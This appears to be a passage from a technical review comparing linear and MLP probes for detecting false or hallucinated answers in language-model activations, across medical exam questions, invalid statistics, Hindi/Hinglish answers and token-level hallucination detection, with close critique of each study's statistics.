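The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday wording, a clinician's shorthand and colloquial internet writing. In shorthand, for example, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" This gave 4,000 texts.

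The researchers prompted four instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) to classify each answer as medically correct or incorrect. The probes used the activation at the last token of the question, before the model replied. The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. On Llama-3-8B, the MLP had about 525,000 parameters and only 800 training texts, so the researchers used a weight penalty and stopped training early. Both probes were trained only on the textbook versions of 400 facts.

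Mishra and colleagues report results from two evaluation protocols. In the main one, the test texts come from the other 100 facts and cover all four registers. Mishra and colleagues give the gain of 0.037 only as an average over the 16 combinations of model and register in this protocol.

An earlier protocol restricted only the textbook test to unseen facts. It tested the other three registers on all 500 facts, so 80% of those texts reworded training material. The MLP's average gain under this protocol was 0.023. In one of the 16 conditions, Llama-3-8B on clinical notes, the MLP scored 0.059 higher than the linear probe and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Memorised facts are unlikely to explain the average gain, because it is larger in the protocol that excludes them.

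Mishra and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals that the MLP extracts no meaningful extra signal. But overlap is a weak test, and they note that it does not show two results to be equal. On notes about unseen facts, for example, the linear probe for Llama-3-8B has an AUC of 0.68, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.74. An MLP with an equally wide interval would have to score about 0.12 higher for the two intervals not to overlap. An interval for the difference between the probes, computed by resampling the facts, could detect a much smaller gain, but they do not report one. The average of 0.037 is also less certain than 16 conditions might suggest, because all of them use the same 100 facts.

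A better linear probe might remove much of the gain. Mishra and colleagues also tried a linear probe based on the difference of class means, which did better than logistic regression on clinical notes. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four models in the earlier protocol, the only protocol with scores for each register.

| Register | Logistic regression | Difference of means | MLP | MLP minus better linear probe |
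|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.807 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.766 | +0.011 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.738 | +0.015 |

On clinical notes, the MLP leads logistic regression by 0.039 but the difference of means by only 0.012. The pattern is similar in the one condition with separate intervals, Llama-3-8B's notes, where the difference of means scored 0.778 and logistic regression 0.732. Switching from logistic regression to the difference of means, another linear probe, therefore gained 0.046, most of what the MLP gained.

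Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty in logistic regression made it fit the textbook style too closely. The algebra points the other way. As the penalty α‖w‖² grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every estimate approaches ½. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the gradient of the logistic loss at that point is −θ/4, where θ is the difference between the class means. The gradient of the penalty is 2αw. The two cancel when

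w = θ/(8α)

A very heavily penalised logistic regression has the same direction as the difference of means. If that direction works better on clinical notes, a stronger penalty would probably have helped the regression on those notes.

The penalty setting, C = 1.0, matches the weak penalty in Lee and colleagues' test on instruction-tuned models. In that test, logistic regression moved ahead of the MLP when the penalty was stronger (a smaller C). The effect of C depends on the scale of the activations and the amount of data, so a stronger penalty could help more or less on medical answers than it did in that test.

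Part of the gain may also come from answer length rather than medical content. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counts words has an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. On the original MedQA options, where word count gives 0.52, the linear probe still averages 0.653, so it detects more than length. There is no MLP score for the original options, so it is unclear whether the MLP is better at judging the answers or only at picking up their length.

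The linear probe's AUC falls by 0.095 on average from textbook prose to the other registers, and by 0.031 on new medical specialties. It falls by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Mishra and colleagues tested the MLP only across registers, so its gain may not hold across different exams.

### Statistics that cannot be right

Checking a reported statistic takes calculation as well as knowledge, so a nonlinear probe might have an advantage. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked for a signal of numerical validity in message threads where four sources disagree about an estimate. In one version, a source puts customer retention at 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a correct interval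 would run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide as the reported one.

Threads on marketing and public health contain other impossible or implausible figures, namely a p-value too small for its test and a correlation too high for the kind of data. When six language models reviewed the retention claim alone, they identified its flaw at least 95% of the time. But within a thread, invalid statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

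To test whether the models represented the flaw, Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They trained each probe to separate valid from invalid statistics in one of the three domains and tested it in another. The linear probe was a difference of means, and the MLP had 256 hidden units. Both used activations from the final prompt token at layer 8 of 64. As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe to distinguish an appropriate method from misplaced technical jargon. The table gives AUCs averaged over the six pairs of training and test domains.

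| Model | What the probe detects | Linear | MLP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Valid statistics | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.01 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Valid statistics | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | Appropriate method | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Appropriate method | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.08 |

The MLP therefore finds no validity signal that the linear probe misses. Pradhan and Goley take the control as evidence that the MLP can find a signal that transfers between domains. The MLP does find one in the control, but it loses much of that signal, which the linear probe finds easily, so it could have missed a weaker validity signal entirely.

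Activations can contain information about validity even when probes transfer poorly. Within the retention threads, a validity probe on OLMo reached an AUC of 0.995, although it may have learned how the impossible interval is written. For single claims outside a thread, linear probes often separated valid from invalid statistics in a new domain, but with the sign reversed whenever public health was involved. Probes trained on public health, for instance, had an AUC of 0.00 on the other two domains.

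A hidden layer cannot fix a reversed sign if the training data come from only one domain. If the sign depends on the domain, validity is a product of two features, like truth and negation, and an MLP could learn it from a mixture of domains. Pradhan and Goley did not train on mixtures, and they tried the MLP only at layer 8, which they chose because the method signal transferred best there. The linear probe did not exceed 0.60 at any layer.

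### Answers that the model wrote itself

In the comparisons on medical and short factual statements, the researchers supplied the text, whereas a chatbot monitor has to catch the model's own errors. With supplied text, each question can have one true and one false answer, so both classes contain equally hard questions. When the model writes one answer per question, the wrong answers come mostly from hard questions. A probe can then do well by detecting difficulty instead of assessing the answer. Researchers also need a way to label thousands of new answers, and one class may be very rare.

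The direction that separates true from false can also differ between supplied answers and answers the model writes. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with questions from TruthfulQA. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.943 on supplied answers. The difference-of-means direction from the supplied answers had an AUC of 0.477 on 817 examples in which the model had written the answer, which is within about one standard error of guessing. The mean-difference directions for the two kinds of answer were nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues give no score for a probe trained on the generated answers, so the result shows a failure of transfer but not whether truth is encoded nonlinearly in those answers.

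Detectors designed for generated answers can fail just as badly on supplied ones. Aiersilan tested methods that sample several answers to a question and measure how much they disagree. On answers supplied by the benchmark, these methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.54, close to chance, because the samples reflect the model's uncertainty about the question and don't depend on the supplied answer.

### English, Hindi and Hinglish

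In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Tanveer Singh compared the probes on generated answers. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about short passages: 1,190 in English, 2,242 in Hindi and 2,242 in Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Singh made the Hinglish texts from the Hindi ones by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations, aiming to replace 40% of these words.

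The probes use activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and from the last token of the finished answer. At both positions, the label is whether the finished answer is faithful or hallucinated, so the probe at the prompt position predicts this before the model has generated the answer.

Singh labelled an answer faithful if its F1 score against the reference answer was at least 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "It is located in Paris", the shares are 1/5 and 1, so F1 is 0.33 and this correct answer would count as hallucinated. A correct English reply to a question with a Hindi reference would also count as hallucinated, which might explain part of the very low share of faithful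 answers outside English. The probes may therefore be detecting wording or language as well as errors.

The linear probe was a logistic regression and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. Singh compared them at the layer where the linear probe did best, with three-fold cross-validation. Each cell below gives the linear probe's AUC, the MLP's AUC and the difference between them.

| Model | Language | Faithful answers | Prompt position | Answer position |
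|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 86.4% | 0.769 / 0.770 (+0.001) | 0.811 / 0.818 (+0.007) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 24.2% | 0.956 / 0.961 (+0.005) | 0.973 / 0.976 (+0.003) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hinglish | 24.4% | 0.932 / 0.934 (+0.002) | 0.949 / 0.955 (+0.006) |
| Mistral-7B | English | 60.9% | 0.755 / 0.785 (+0.030) | 0.894 / 0.903 (+0.009) |
| Mistral-7B | Hindi | 0.8% | 0.947 / 0.890 (−0.057) | 0.990 / 0.982 (−0.008) |
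| Mistral-7B | Hinglish | under 1% | 0.893 / 0.699 (−0.194) | 0.977 / 0.966 (−0.011) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 81.5% | 0.771 / 0.779 (+0.008) | 0.837 / 0.850 (+0.013) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | 3.3% | 0.968 / 0.965 (−0.003) | 0.983 / 0.954 (−0.029) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinglish | 5.9% | 0.962 / 0.956 (−0.006) | 0.981 / 0.977 (−0.004) |

The MLP scores higher than the linear probe in 10 of the 18 comparisons, including all six in English. Its largest gain is 0.030. Its largest loss is 0.194, for Mistral on Hinglish at the prompt position. Singh attributes this loss to overfitting, because few of Mistral's Hinglish answers are faithful.

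The other results support this explanation. The MLP beats the linear probe wherever the rarer class has at least about 160 examples, and trails it elsewhere. For Mistral in Hindi, only 17 answers are faithful. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 1/17, or 0.06, which is as much as the MLP trails the linear probe at the prompt position. Choosing the layer by the linear probe's score also favours the linear probe, especially when the scores are this noisy. Singh describes giving extra weight to the rarer class only for the linear probe, so the MLP may have been trained without it.

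The English gains are more consistent, and appear despite the choice of layer. They average 0.011, or 0.008 without the largest. All six comparisons favour the MLP, which would happen once in 64 times if each were an independent coin toss. They are not independent, however, because the three models answered the same questions and the two positions share the same answers. Singh reports no confidence intervals.

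### Hallucinated names and dates in long answers

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report much larger gains. Their detector scores each token of a generated text to flag invented names, dates and citations. They replace the usual linear probe with an MLP, which they argue can capture nonlinear patterns that a linear probe misses. To produce the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for evidence about each name or date.

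The table compares the two probes on four datasets. "Recall at 10%" is the share of hallucinated tokens that a probe detects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens. The last column gives recall at the probe's ordinary threshold. Each cell lists the linear probe's result first.

| Dataset | Reported AUC | Recall at 10% | Ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 / 0.953 | 0.689 / 0.702 | 0.528 / 0.572 |
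| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 / 0.940 | 0.610 / 0.640 | 0.580 / 0.078 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 / 0.955 | 0.735 / 0.770 | 0.380 / 0.490 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 / 0.922 | 0.173 / 0.689 | 0.326 / 0.448 |

The reported AUC rises by 0.051 on both LongFact sets and by 0.089 on TriviaQA, and falls by 0.010 on HealthBench. The reported values are probably not AUCs, because the accuracy Liang and Wang give for each probe equals its AUC to four decimal places in all eight cases.

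Their precision and recall figures help to show which measure is correct. If a share π of tokens is hallucinated, a probe with recall r and precision P has an accuracy of

1 − π[(1 − r) + r(1/P − 1)]

The first term in the brackets counts missed hallucinations and the second counts false alarms. Both probes were tested on the same tokens, so if the column contains accuracies, solving for π should give the same value for both. On HealthBench it does, at 2.9%. The two values are also close on LongFact-Augmented (6.3% and 5.9%) and fairly close on TriviaQA, but not on LongFact.

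Accuracy is a poor measure when hallucinated tokens are this rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be about 97% accurate on HealthBench, better than either probe. On LongFact-Augmented, it would be about 94% accurate, the same as the MLP, which detects only 8% of the hallucinated tokens. The apparent gain of 0.051 on that dataset could come entirely from fewer false alarms.

Recall at 10% is more informative, and the MLP scores higher than the linear probe on all four datasets, by 0.516 on TriviaQA and by 0.013 to 0.035 on the other three. The MLP's TriviaQA figure, 0.6891, is identical to the linear probe's on LongFact, so it may be a copying error.

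Liang and Wang also changed more than the hidden layers. They searched automatically for the best layer and introduced a training loss that gives more weight to difficult tokens, scores whole phrases as well as single tokens, and discourages the probe from flagging too much. They don't specify whether the linear probe used this loss. Removing the term that discourages flagging lowered the reported AUC by 0.057, which is more than the MLP's lead on either LongFact set.

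The two probes may have read different activations. Liang and Wang write that the language model was frozen, but they also mention adapters, small trainable additions that change a model's activations. They report that the language-modelling loss converged faster with the MLP than with the linear probe, which could not happen if the model were frozen. If the activations did differ, the difference between the probes' results cannot be attributed to the MLP's nonlinearity, because training could have made each model's activations easier for its own probe to classify.

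Lee and colleagues accept that the gain is real and suggest that it arises because flagging tokens in free text differs from judging whole supplied answers. That is possible, but the gain is only about 0.01 in Singh's English results on generated answers.

Medical exam answers provide the best evidence of a gain from nonlinear probes, although tuning the linear probe's penalty would probably reduce the 0.037 gain and could remove it. The gain on English answers about passages is smaller but consistent across three models. The Hindi and Hinglish results depend mainly on how many faithful answers the probes had to learn from. The test on invalid statistics showed no gain.
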